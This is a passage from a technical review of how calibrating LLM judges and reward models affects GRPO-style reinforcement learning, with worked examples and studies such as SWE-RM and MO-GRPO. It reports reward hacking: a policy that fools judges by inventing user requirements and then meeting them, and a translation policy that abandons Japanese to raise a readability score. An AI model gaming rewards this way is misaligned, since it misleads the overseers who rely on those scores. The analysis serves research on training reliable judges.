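| Reasoning, 4B, imitation then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | Rises |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | Rises |

The judge with the best agreement in the table led to a collapse. The 8B judge trained only by reinforcement learning and the 4B judge that first imitated the reference judge's reasoning differ by 0.1 points in agreement, but their policies had opposite outcomes. A plausible explanation is that imitation passed on the reference judge's blind spots along with its standards, so outputs that fooled the small judge also fooled the reference judge.

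The trick even worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. On the creative-writing portion, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, but it scored only 39.1% on the harder technical prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, almost level with o3. This policy added invented requirements to the user's request in its outputs and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own.

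This limits what recalibration against a stronger judge can achieve. If a developer had fitted a new map on the Llama policy's final outputs using labels from gpt-oss-120b, the map would have looked accurate, because the training judge's scores near 9 would have matched labels near 9. Labels from people who read the outputs would have exposed the problem immediately.

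## Whether calibration changes the direction of the policy gradient

Whether calibration changes the direction of the policy gradient depends on the shape of the calibration map and on how the optimizer turns scores into advantages. The policy update uses advantages, not scores, and computing them removes some of the errors that calibration corrects, so even an accurate map can make no difference to training. Other corrections do affect the advantages, and some reverse an update, making an output less likely instead of more likely.

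### Shifts and rescalings

The simplest maps have the form $g(r)=ar+b$ with $a>0$. For a group of outputs to one prompt,

$$g(r_i)-\operatorname{mean}(g(r)) = a\,\big(r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)\big).$$

Subtracting the group mean cancels the shift $b$. If a judge scores every output 0.3 too high, subtracting 0.3 corrects the reported average but does not change the training run. This holds even if the shift differs between prompts, because each prompt has its own group mean.

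Adding a constant to every score would leave the expected gradient unchanged even without subtracting the group mean, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one and so $\mathbb{E}[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi\,]=0$ for any constant $b$. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses this result in its analysis. Without the group mean, the shift would change only how noisy the gradient estimate is.

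The factor $a$ cancels too if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, because $a$ also multiplies the standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, so the cancellation isn't quite exact when the scores hardly differ. Without the division, every advantage is multiplied by $a$, which under plain gradient ascent has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $a$. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, which removes most of a constant factor.

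With a KL penalty, rescaling the scores without the division changes the balance between reward and penalty, and the exponential tilt becomes $e^{\beta a r}$. A map that doubles the spread of the scores with $\beta=5$ gives the same ideal policy as the raw scores with $\beta=10$. A developer who switches to calibrated scores and keeps the old KL coefficient therefore changes how far the policy can move. With the division, the advantages have the same overall size whatever $a$ is, so the balance does not change.

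When a judge gives only two verdicts, any increasing calibration map just shifts and rescales the scores. Standard GRPO's normalization removes both changes, so replacing "accept = 1, reject = 0" with calibrated values of 0.85 and 0.20 leaves the update the same. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that this update is exactly the average gradient of the accepted outputs minus that of the rejected ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the 0-or-1 verdicts.

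Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope and adds a shift, so it cancels in the same way if the reward is the log-odds. More commonly, the reward is the probability, and Platt scaling doesn't cancel because it is a nonlinear function of the probability.

### Several rewards in one sum

Developers often add a judge's score to other rewards, and rescaling the judge's scores can then change the gradient's direction even under standard GRPO. Suppose one output scores 0.6 from the judge and 0.9 for readability, and another scores 0.8 and 0.6. The first has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. If calibration doubles the judge's scores, the second has the higher total, 2.2 to 2.1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation only after adding the rewards, so the division can't restore the original order.

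*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each reward in a sum influences the advantage. When the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy trains almost entirely on the second reward.

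Their translation experiments show what this can do. They trained three small models to translate English into Japanese, with a reward that added BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality, to a Japanese readability score. Readability varied more within groups. MO-GRPO, their remedy, standardizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which makes it immune to shifting or rescaling any one reward. For Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-4o-mini comparing the translations with the base model's, the results were:

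| Training method | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The GRPO policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually avoided using Japanese at all. One of its outputs was an English sentence with a readability score of 0.99. When the same model was trained to translate into Chinese with a similar pair of rewards, 68.7% of the GRPO policy's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% for the base model and 5.6% for MO-GRPO. But GRPO raised the win rates of the other two models on Japanese. Only one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was also tested on Chinese, and GRPO raised its win rate there too.

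Scale was only part of the problem. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate on Chinese rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. They also tried replacing the group statistics with fixed ones, using each reward's mean and standard deviation on 2021 translation data. This prevented the collapse about as well, so a sensible fixed scale can be enough. But the statistics differed on other translation datasets, which they report made learning unstable, so a fixed rescaling has the same weakness as a frozen calibration map.

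*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes only the denominator in GRPO. In the paper's example, one of three rewards supplies 91% of the variance in the group's total and so largely determines the denominator. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, which don't depend on scale. All the outputs in a group share the denominator, so this changes how much each prompt counts but not which of its outputs are reinforced. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of held-out LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% under GRPO.

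Adding a constant to one reward still has no effect on the gradient's direction when rewards are summed, but it can change the direction when they are multiplied. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a driving planner with a score for comfort, speed and progress that is multiplied by zero if the car crashes or leaves the drivable area. Adding 0.5 to that score before the multiplication would raise a safe trajectory from 0.3 to 0.8 but leave a crash at zero, widening the gap between them.

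### How an order-preserving map reverses an update

In a hypothetical example, a judge gives four outputs to one prompt raw scores of 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. These scores are too high, and the right correction lowers the log-odds of each by 2.

| Output | Raw score | Raw advantage | Calibrated score | Calibrated advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.275 | 0.12 | −0.287 |
| 2 | 0.80 | +0.025 | 0.35 | −0.055 |
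| 3 | 0.85 | +0.075 | 0.43 | +0.028 |
| 4 | 0.95 | +0.175 | 0.72 | +0.314 |

Calibration hasn't changed the order of the outputs, but it has moved output 2 from slightly above average to below average. Training on the raw scores therefore makes output 2 more likely, while training on the calibrated scores makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this disagreement, because it never changes a sign. Output 2's standardized advantage is +0.15 with the raw scores and −0.26 with the calibrated scores.

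This happens because the average of the calibrated scores differs from the calibrated value of the average raw score. The raw average is 0.775. The calibrated average is 0.406, which corresponds to a raw score of 0.835, so the advantage of any output with a raw score between 0.775 and 0.835 changes from positive to negative. This map stretches differences near the top of the scale and shrinks them lower down, so output 4 pulls the calibrated average up. A map that corrects an overly harsh judge curves the other way, which lowers the raw score an output needs for a positive advantage.

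If the calibrated scores are the true success rates, the negative sign is correct, because output 2 succeeds 35% of the time and the group averages 41%. The argument that calibrated rewards give unbiased gradients is based on this intuition. Researchers have measured such reversals in real training runs.

The angle between the raw and calibrated updates depends on the lengths of the outputs' gradients and the angles between them. If the four gradients had equal length and were at right angles to each other, the two updates would differ by only 21 degrees. In that case, an increasing map could never turn the update by more than 90 degrees, because the covariance between a score and an increasing function of it is never negative.

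This limit no longer holds when outputs share features, as real outputs do. Suppose outputs 1 and 4 are terse and outputs 2 and 3 are chatty. The terse outputs have an average raw score of 0.725 and the chatty ones 0.825, so training on raw scores pushes the policy toward chattiness. After calibration the averages are 0.42 for terse and 0.39 for chatty, so training pushes the policy toward terseness. If the update could change only style, the two updates would point in exactly opposite directions, even though both sets of scores rank the four outputs in the same order.

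Some methods prevent a transformation from changing the sign of an advantage. With only two outputs per group, the higher-scoring one is always above the average, and dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. Any strictly increasing map of the scores then has no effect. Another option is to transform the advantage instead of the score. After subtracting the mean, *Smooth Operator* (2026) multiplies each advantage by a power of the reward, which is positive and so can't change the advantage's sign.

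*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the size of the scores and uses only their ranking. The best output in a group gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the rest are evenly spaced between them. Any strictly increasing calibration map leaves these advantages unchanged. This is useful because reward models are trained on comparisons, and the differences between their scores are often unreliable. In tests on summarization and chat with Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GOPO reached higher rewards than GRPO at the same training step and mostly won when an LLM judge compared the outputs.

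Part of that lead may come from larger updates. With eight outputs per group, the average squared advantage is 1.71 times as large as in GRPO, and Choi and colleagues note that the policy also moves away from its starting point faster. Ranks also discard information that good calibration provides, since scores of 0.12, 0.35, 0.43 and 0.72 get the same advantages as 0.12, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.72.

### Breaking ties

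Suppose a judge gives each of four outputs for a prompt the integer score 4. Every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A calibration map can't change this, because a function of the score gives equal scores equal values. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, can separate the outputs because it uses more than the most likely token. If the expected scores are 3.92, 3.98, 4.03 and 4.07, the advantages are −0.08, −0.02, +0.03 and +0.07.

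Ties like this are common. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for research ideas, found that judges restricted to integer ratings often tied in more than 40–60% of comparisons, while its own reward models, which produce continuous scores, tied in about 1% or less. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), the stronger of two LLM judges scored so many descriptions 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied. When the same judge ranked the descriptions instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

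In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a finer scale improves the policy. Their judges checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria, giving each criterion either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties in all eight settings and fewer groups without any signal in seven. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of eight with the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, though many of the gaps were within the variation between runs. That judge's ratings were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, measured against the majority vote of three larger models. A less accurate score can apparently train a better policy if it separates more outputs.

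Standard GRPO magnifies small differences, which is a danger here as it was with the earlier scores of 0.79 to 0.81. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the four expected scores above get advantages of −1.43, −0.36, +0.53 and +1.25, about the same as scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would get.

Scaling up small differences is useful if they reflect quality, but if they are noise, it produces a full-size update that is mostly noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models judge errors as independent and normally distributed. Under that model, in groups of eight, an output one standard deviation better than average gets an advantage with the right sign about 86% of the time if the errors are as large as the true differences, and 58% of the time if they are five times as large. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a prompt's normalized update grows at least in inverse proportion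 to the variance of its rewards.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which the reward for recommending a film is the share of Reddit users who suggested it. If one list in a group of eight contains a film that one of 40 users named, and the other lists score zero, that list gets an advantage of about 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. It would get the same advantage if all 40 users had named the film. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a control on list length, trained normally. Li, Jiang and colleagues call this amplification of a small reward a worst case.

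*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested four variants of the normalization on school mathematics with exact answer checks. They ended within 4 percentage points of each other, though after only 80 steps of training a 1-billion-parameter model. Probability-weighted judge scores are dense and noisy, so they fit better with an optimizer that doesn't divide.

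### Corrections that change the order

An increasing map cannot rank a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one. To do that, a correction needs information besides the score, such as length. Suppose a judge favors long answers, and the correction subtracts 0.02 per 100 words. A 600-word answer that scored 0.84 drops to 0.72, which puts it behind a 300-word answer that drops from 0.80 to 0.74. If all the answers had the same length, the correction would shift every score equally and cancel out of the gradient.

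Averaging over option orders works similarly. Many judges compare an output with a reference answer and favor whichever comes first. Suppose output A gets a win probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, while output B gets 0.70 and 0.66. A judge that always sees the output first ranks A higher, but after averaging over both orders, B leads by 0.68 to 0.60. Averaging matters because position affects some outputs more than others; a bias of the same size for every output would have cancelled anyway.

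Small corrections can reorder only outputs with similar scores. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) gives the bound that if no score moves by more than $\eta$, two outputs can switch order only if their original scores were within $2\eta$ of each other. For example, a length correction of up to 0.05 in either direction can close a gap by at most 0.1, so it can't move an honest answer above a fluent bluff that scores 0.2 higher.

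### How maps reweight prompts

A curved calibration map also changes how much each prompt contributes to the gradient. For example, the same correction, which lowers the log-odds by 2, can be applied to two prompts with two outputs each. The raw scores are 0.45 and 0.55 on the first prompt and 0.85 and 0.95 on the second, so both gaps are 0.10. After calibration, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.29. If the optimizer only subtracts each prompt's mean score, the second prompt has nearly seven times the influence of the first. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the outputs on each prompt get advantages of +1 and −1 both before and after calibration.

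So the division erases a distinction that calibration has just established. In large groups, it rescales each prompt's gradient without changing its direction, as *SocialRL* (2026) shows, but an update averages over many prompts, and scaling their gradients differently changes the direction of the average. On right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO and Dr. GRPO maximize different increasing functions of the success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) points out that all such functions have the same solution when there is only one prompt. With several prompts, the choice of function affects which ones the model improves on first, though a model flexible enough to solve every prompt would reach the same solution with either function.

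Losing the size of the score differences matters only if that size means something, as it did in Plan-R1. Nearly 80% of the groups contained no safety violation, and the trajectories in those groups differed mainly in things like comfort. Dividing by the standard deviation gave these small differences the same weight as the difference between a crash and a safe drive. Tang and colleagues divided by a fixed constant instead, which let the rare dangerous scenes dominate the update again.

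Ge and colleagues defend dividing by the standard deviation. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to the variance of its rewards, so the division allows larger steps where the objective is flatter. In their experiments, this helped a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the middle of training and had no clear effect on a 7-billion-parameter one. Their proof assumes exact rewards, so it doesn't cover a judge whose small score differences are noise.

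*CurveRL* (2026) weights each prompt by where its success rate ranks among all prompts, so any distortion of the success rates that preserves their order leaves the weights unchanged.

### The same outputs scored twice

Even with a fixed map, the advantages of the whole group change if the judge gives just one output a different score on a second reading. If the judge raises output 1 in the example above from 0.50 to 0.70, the raw average rises from 0.775 to 0.825, and the standardized advantage of output 2 falls from +0.15 to −0.28, although output 2 and its score are unchanged.

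In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rescoring the same outputs changes the direction of the policy update. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on open-ended tasks, saved groups of outputs with the current policy, and had the same grader score each group twice. The second scoring shifted the advantages of a whole group together, so the errors weren't independent across outputs. When they computed policy updates from both sets of advantages, some pairs of updates pointed more than 90 degrees apart (a negative inner product). Similar changes in the advantages also had different effects at different stages of training, because the outputs' gradients had changed.

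Their method tries to keep only the updates that a second scoring would support. It uses groups scored twice before training to estimate how far the advantages typically move between scorings, and it draws an ellipsoid of that size around each new group's advantages. It checks the update against the least favorable point in the ellipsoid, shrinks the update if necessary, and skips the group if no version passes. The original update reversed under the second scoring in 3.5% of the groups that passed and 11.8% of those that failed.

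On Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average over ten benchmarks from 55.4 with GRPO to 60.3 and took about 25% more computing time. Skipping the same number of groups at random gave 54.8, so the gain came from which groups the method skipped.

Huang and colleagues also tested the invariance result directly in SetGRPO by applying maps such as $2r+1$ and $3r-2$ to the rewards of saved groups. This barely changed the updates, whose cosine similarity to the originals was at least 0.9995, and it changed no decision to keep or skip a group. Asking the grader to score again, however, sometimes reversed the update.

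The method guarantees that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the ellipsoid contains the advantages that a second scoring would produce. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration groups and the new groups come from the same process, with the same way of sampling outputs and the same scoring procedure. Reinforcement learning breaks this condition because it changes the policy that produces the outputs. If the grader is less consistent on the new kinds of output, the ellipsoid is too small.

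Huang and colleagues tested their fixed thresholds after 0, 100, 250 and 500 training steps, and the rate of reversals among accepted groups stayed low. But they reused the same saved outputs each time and updated only the gradients, so the test shows that the rule still works when the policy's gradients change, but not whether it works when the policy's outputs change. The guarantee also covers only agreement between two scorings by one grader, so a grader that gives a fake refusal the top score both times would pass.

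### The answer for each map and optimizer

With a single judge and standard GRPO, correcting only the scale of the scores helps with reporting but doesn't affect training. A nonlinear correction, such as Platt scaling on probabilities, does change training when groups have three or more outputs. The table lists what each kind of correction can do.

| Correction | Subtract the mean (Dr. GRPO) | Also divide by the spread (GRPO) | Use ranks only (GOPO) |
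|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Positive rescaling | Changes the step size and the balance with the KL penalty | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rescaling one of several summed rewards | Can reorder outputs | Can reorder outputs | Can reorder outputs |
| Strictly increasing curve | Can reverse the sign of middling outputs; reweights prompts | Can reverse the sign of middling outputs | Nothing |
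| Probability weighting of tied scores | Adds small updates | Adds full-size updates, including from noise | Adds full-size updates, including from noise |
| Correction that uses length, format or option order | Can reorder outputs | Can reorder outputs | Can reorder outputs |

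## Two code verifiers that pick equally well but train differently

A developer who uses a judge only to pick the best of many outputs can mostly ignore calibration, because an increasing calibration map keeps the outputs in the same order. But in *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) found two code verifiers that picked equally well and trained differently. They attribute the worse training to poor ranking and poor calibration, and argue that a calibrated reward adds no systematic bias to the policy gradient.

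### Equal picks, unequal training runs

A coding agent receives an issue (a bug report or feature request) from a real code repository, reads and edits files over many turns, and submits a patch. Tests can show whether the patch works, but many repositories lack reliable ones, so Shum and colleagues trained language models, which they call verifiers, to judge the work without running the code. A verifier reads the record of the agent's attempt and the patch, then answers YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of both answers.

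They tested verifiers on 32 attempts at each of the 500 human-checked issues in SWE-bench Verified. The AUROC and ECE below are for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a strong coding model.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from picking the top-scoring attempt | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Reinforcement learning | Improves smoothly | Becomes unstable and collapses |

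Shum and colleagues used a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B as the policy. It made 16 attempts per issue. They computed advantages from the group's mean and standard deviation, as in GRPO, and used no KL penalty.

Picking depends only on which attempt scores highest, while training uses the scores of the whole group. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at an issue and two are right. One verifier gives the right ones 0.9 and 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1. Another gives the right ones 0.9 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.6 and 0.5. Both pick the same correct patch. But the second verifier's average score is 0.55, so training makes the right attempt that scored 0.2 less likely and the wrong attempt that scored 0.6 more likely. Shum and colleagues saw this kind of overlap when they plotted scores for eight randomly chosen issues. Verifier B often gave correct attempts low scores and wrong attempts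 high ones, while verifier A mostly separated them.

The AUROC gap of 0.095 is weaker evidence than it looks. AUROC compares pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. Shum and colleagues compute it over all 16,000 attempts together, and at most one in 500 of those pairs comes from a single issue. The rest pair attempts at different issues, so a verifier could raise this AUROC just by recognizing easy issues, as in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts. In their appendix, they treat one minus the AUROC as the share of pairs that push the policy the wrong way, which would be 24% for A and 33% for B, but that interpretation requires an AUROC computed within each issue.

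### Results on other benchmarks

Shum and colleagues then trained a final verifier, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 attempts and compared four rewards for reinforcement learning. In this comparison, they used a third verifier, trained on only 5,000 attempts, instead of B as the poorly calibrated one. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each trained policy solved.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
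|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM plus tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The drop from 20.4 to 12.0 on SWE-bench Live is large, and the other benchmarks show the same pattern. The comparison leaves out the starting policy, so it doesn't show whether the poor verifier made the policy worse or just failed to improve it.

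The combined reward adds 1 to the verifier's score if the patch passes the tests and subtracts 0.5 if the agent never finishes. A failing attempt can't score above a passing one, so the verifier's mistakes matter only among attempts with the same test result. Training with this reward reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for training with tests alone.

A low AUROC doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter coding policy against an older verifier, DeepSWE, whose AUROC on their test set was 0.667, almost the same as B's. The policy solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified both before and after training. When trained against their own verifier, which searches the repository for evidence and has an AUROC of 0.810, the policy reached 62.0%, close to the 62.4% it reached with real tests. The match with B is only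 rough, because AUROC, like calibration, depends on whose outputs the verifier scores. Shum and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.740 for the DeepSWE verifier on Qwen3-Coder-Max's attempts.

### Training the verifier on one model's outputs or several

Shum and colleagues also varied which model's attempts they trained the verifier on. They tested each verifier on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, after training it on attempts by the same model, by Claude Sonnet 4, or by a mixture. They call training on the same model's attempts "on-policy", but neither Qwen3-Coder model was the policy in their reinforcement learning runs.

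| Tested on | Verifier trained on | AUROC | ECE | Issues solved with best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Flash | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Flash | Claude | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Flash | Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Max | Max | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Max | Claude | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Max | Mixture | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Training on the mixture gave the best AUROC for both models and by far the best calibration for Flash. For Max, training on the model's own attempts gave better calibration. The mixture also came last at picking for Max, though the gap between 71.0% and 70.2% is only four issues out of 500. Surprisingly, the verifier trained on Flash's attempts was worse calibrated on Flash than the one trained on Claude's, so matching the source of the outputs evidently isn't enough for good calibration.

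None of these verifiers was used in a reported reinforcement learning run, so the ablation shows how well they transfer between fixed models, not how well they work as a policy changes. Results for the final SWE-RM verifier are similarly suggestive. Its ECE is about 0.05 on the two Qwen3-Coder models, which supplied some of its training data, and 0.080 on OpenHands-LM-32B, which didn't.

### The argument that calibration removes gradient bias

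In the appendix, Shum and colleagues try to explain why calibration should matter for training. Let $c$ be 1 if an attempt is correct and 0 if not, $r$ the verifier's score, and $g$ the log-probability gradient $\nabla\log\pi$. Training on correctness would follow the gradient $\mathbb{E}[c\,g]$, while training on the score follows $\mathbb{E}[r\,g]$. If the score is calibrated on the policy's outputs, then $\mathbb{E}[c\mid r]=r$, from which they conclude that the two gradients are equal.

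The conclusion doesn't follow. Calibration allows $r$ to replace $c$ when the other factor depends only on the score, but $g$ differs between attempts with the same score. The full difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,g]-\mathbb{E}[c\,g] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[c\mid r])\,g\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(c,g\mid r)\big].$$

Shum and colleagues present the first term as the entire difference. It comes from miscalibration and disappears when the score is calibrated. The second term remains whenever correctness correlates with the gradient among attempts with equal scores, unless these correlations cancel across scores.

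The simplest case is the earlier judge, which was perfectly calibrated and gave every answer 0.52. The gradient of a constant reward is zero, so the missing covariance term is the entire true gradient.

With that judge the policy merely fails to learn. A calibrated score can also push it the wrong way. Suppose a policy's outputs to one prompt are as follows, and training can change only how often it writes long ones:

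| Output | Share | Score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Short | 20% | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Long | 20% | 0.3 | 0 |
| Short | 30% | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Outputs scored 0.7 are right 70% of the time and outputs scored 0.3 are right 30% of the time, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is 0.70, higher than verifier B's. But long outputs score 0.54 on average and are right 30% of the time, while short ones score 0.46 and are right 70% of the time. Training on the score therefore makes the policy write long outputs. If it ends up writing only long outputs, the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and the success rate falls from 50% to 30%.

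This doesn't contradict the favorable case for the exponential tilt, because this policy can't make both kinds of output scored 0.7 more common by the same factor.

The appendix contains no assumption that closes the gap. Assuming that correctness and the gradient are uncorrelated among attempts with equal scores would close it, but that is hard to believe of a real policy, because training is supposed to change features that affect correctness. They also can't mean calibration for each individual attempt. They treat every attempt as either right or wrong, so only a perfect verifier, with scores of 0 and 1, would be calibrated in that sense.

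Calibration does not measure what statisticians call grouping loss, the variation in true success rates among cases with the same score. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) show how to estimate a lower bound on this loss by splitting cases with equal scores into subgroups and comparing their success rates. They also found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably when the data shifted. In the example above, splitting equal-score cases by length would expose the problem.

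The same covariance determines whether the score stays calibrated after the next update. A small training step multiplies each output's probability by roughly one plus a small multiple of the component of $g$ along the direction of the step. The new calibration error at each score is then proportional to the covariance between correctness and that component, by the earlier formula. If the covariance is zero at every score, the gradient has no bias and, to a first approximation, the score stays calibrated. In the example the covariance isn't zero, so the score of 0.7 starts to overstate the success rate as long outputs become more common.

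A high ECE doesn't always mean a large distortion of the gradient, although Shum and colleagues also claim that it does. A constant shift of 0.2 would produce an ECE like B's but cancel out of the gradient. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) points out that only the part of the bias that varies within a group affects the gradient. Nor does miscalibration always make the gradient noisier, as Shum and colleagues say it does. If every score were half its calibrated value, the gradient would be half as large and its variance a quarter as large.

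### Why the cause of the collapse remains open

The two verifiers differed in their training data as well as their calibration. Shum and colleagues trained each on 20,000 attempts. A's data had two correct attempts for every wrong one and came from several models and datasets. B's had four wrong attempts for every correct one, and all of them came from Claude Sonnet 4 on a single dataset. B was therefore trained on no Qwen attempts before it graded a Qwen policy, which alone could have hurt both its ranking and its calibration.

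Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar result outside coding in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark predicts how well a reward model picks the best of many outputs, but a high-scoring reward model can still train a poor policy if it comes from a different model family than the policy. Shum and colleagues built their verifiers on the same Qwen model as the policy, so a difference in model family can't explain the collapse, but a mismatch in the training data might.

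The spread of the scores also affects how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model with perfect ranking trains a policy very slowly if its scores barely differ among the outputs the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly identical scores to another's. Dividing the scores by their group's standard deviation offsets much of the effect of a small spread.

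The reported AUROC and ECE for A and B were measured on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, far more than the trained policy ever did. We can't tell from them whether A was calibrated on the policy's attempts at the start of training, let alone at the end.

Another of their ablations comes closer to separating calibration from ranking. When they changed the training data from two correct attempts per wrong one to eight wrong attempts per correct one, ECE on Max's attempts rose from 0.121 to 0.541, but AUROC fell only from 0.755 to 0.738 and the best-of-32 result from 71.0% to 70.6%. Much of this looks like label shift. A verifier trained on data with one correct attempt in nine would understate the log-odds by about 2.8 when grading a model that is right 67% of the time, giving a score of 0.20 where 0.80 would be calibrated. Label shift doesn't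 explain everything, since training on four wrong attempts per correct one gave a lower ECE than training on two wrong attempts per correct one. Reinforcement learning with these verifiers would have tested the effect of calibration with ranking nearly fixed, but Shum and colleagues report no such runs.

A cleaner test would be to fit an increasing calibration map to B's scores, then train one policy on the raw scores and another on the calibrated ones. The map would not change the ranking, so any difference between the runs would come from calibration. GRPO-style normalization would remove a simple shift or rescaling, but B's errors went in both directions, so the map would be more than that. If both policies collapsed, ranking would be the more likely cause. Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't run this test either, but they compared two judges built on the same model and measured both calibration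 and within-group ranking on the policy's own answers during training.

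## A judge calibrated once and frozen: reinforcement learning on mathematics

Mathematics problems with known answers let researchers check whether a judge stays calibrated on the policy it is training. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated two judges once, froze them, trained a policy against each, and compared the scores with the answer key throughout training. On a broad set of problems, the better judge's average score stayed within about 0.05 of the policy's true success rate. On problems the policy mostly failed, the same judge with the same calibration map became overconfident.

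### Two judges built on the same model

Both judges use the language model Qwen3.8-27B and receive the same prompt, which gives a problem and a response and asks whether the final answer is correct. The softmax judge takes its score from the probabilities of the next token, as G-EVAL does. The decision judge takes its score from an extra output layer trained to choose among named options in general decision tasks. Neither judge writes any reasoning before scoring. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the decision judge, so they were testing their own company's product against an alternative.

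Each judge's result is the average over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect". Without this averaging, the softmax judge lost 5.4 points of accuracy on one set of test answers, while the decision judge lost no more than 0.8 points on any benchmark.

The 1,024 labelled answers used for Platt scaling came from a benchmark for predicting which reward models train good policies, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem from a model and dropped the problem if fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. The calibration data therefore had almost no problems that the answering model almost always or almost never solved, while the later training data had many of both.

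The decision judge's map has a shift of −0.56 and turns a raw score of 0.90 into 0.85. The softmax judge's map has a smaller slope and a shift of −0.80, and turns the same score into 0.69.

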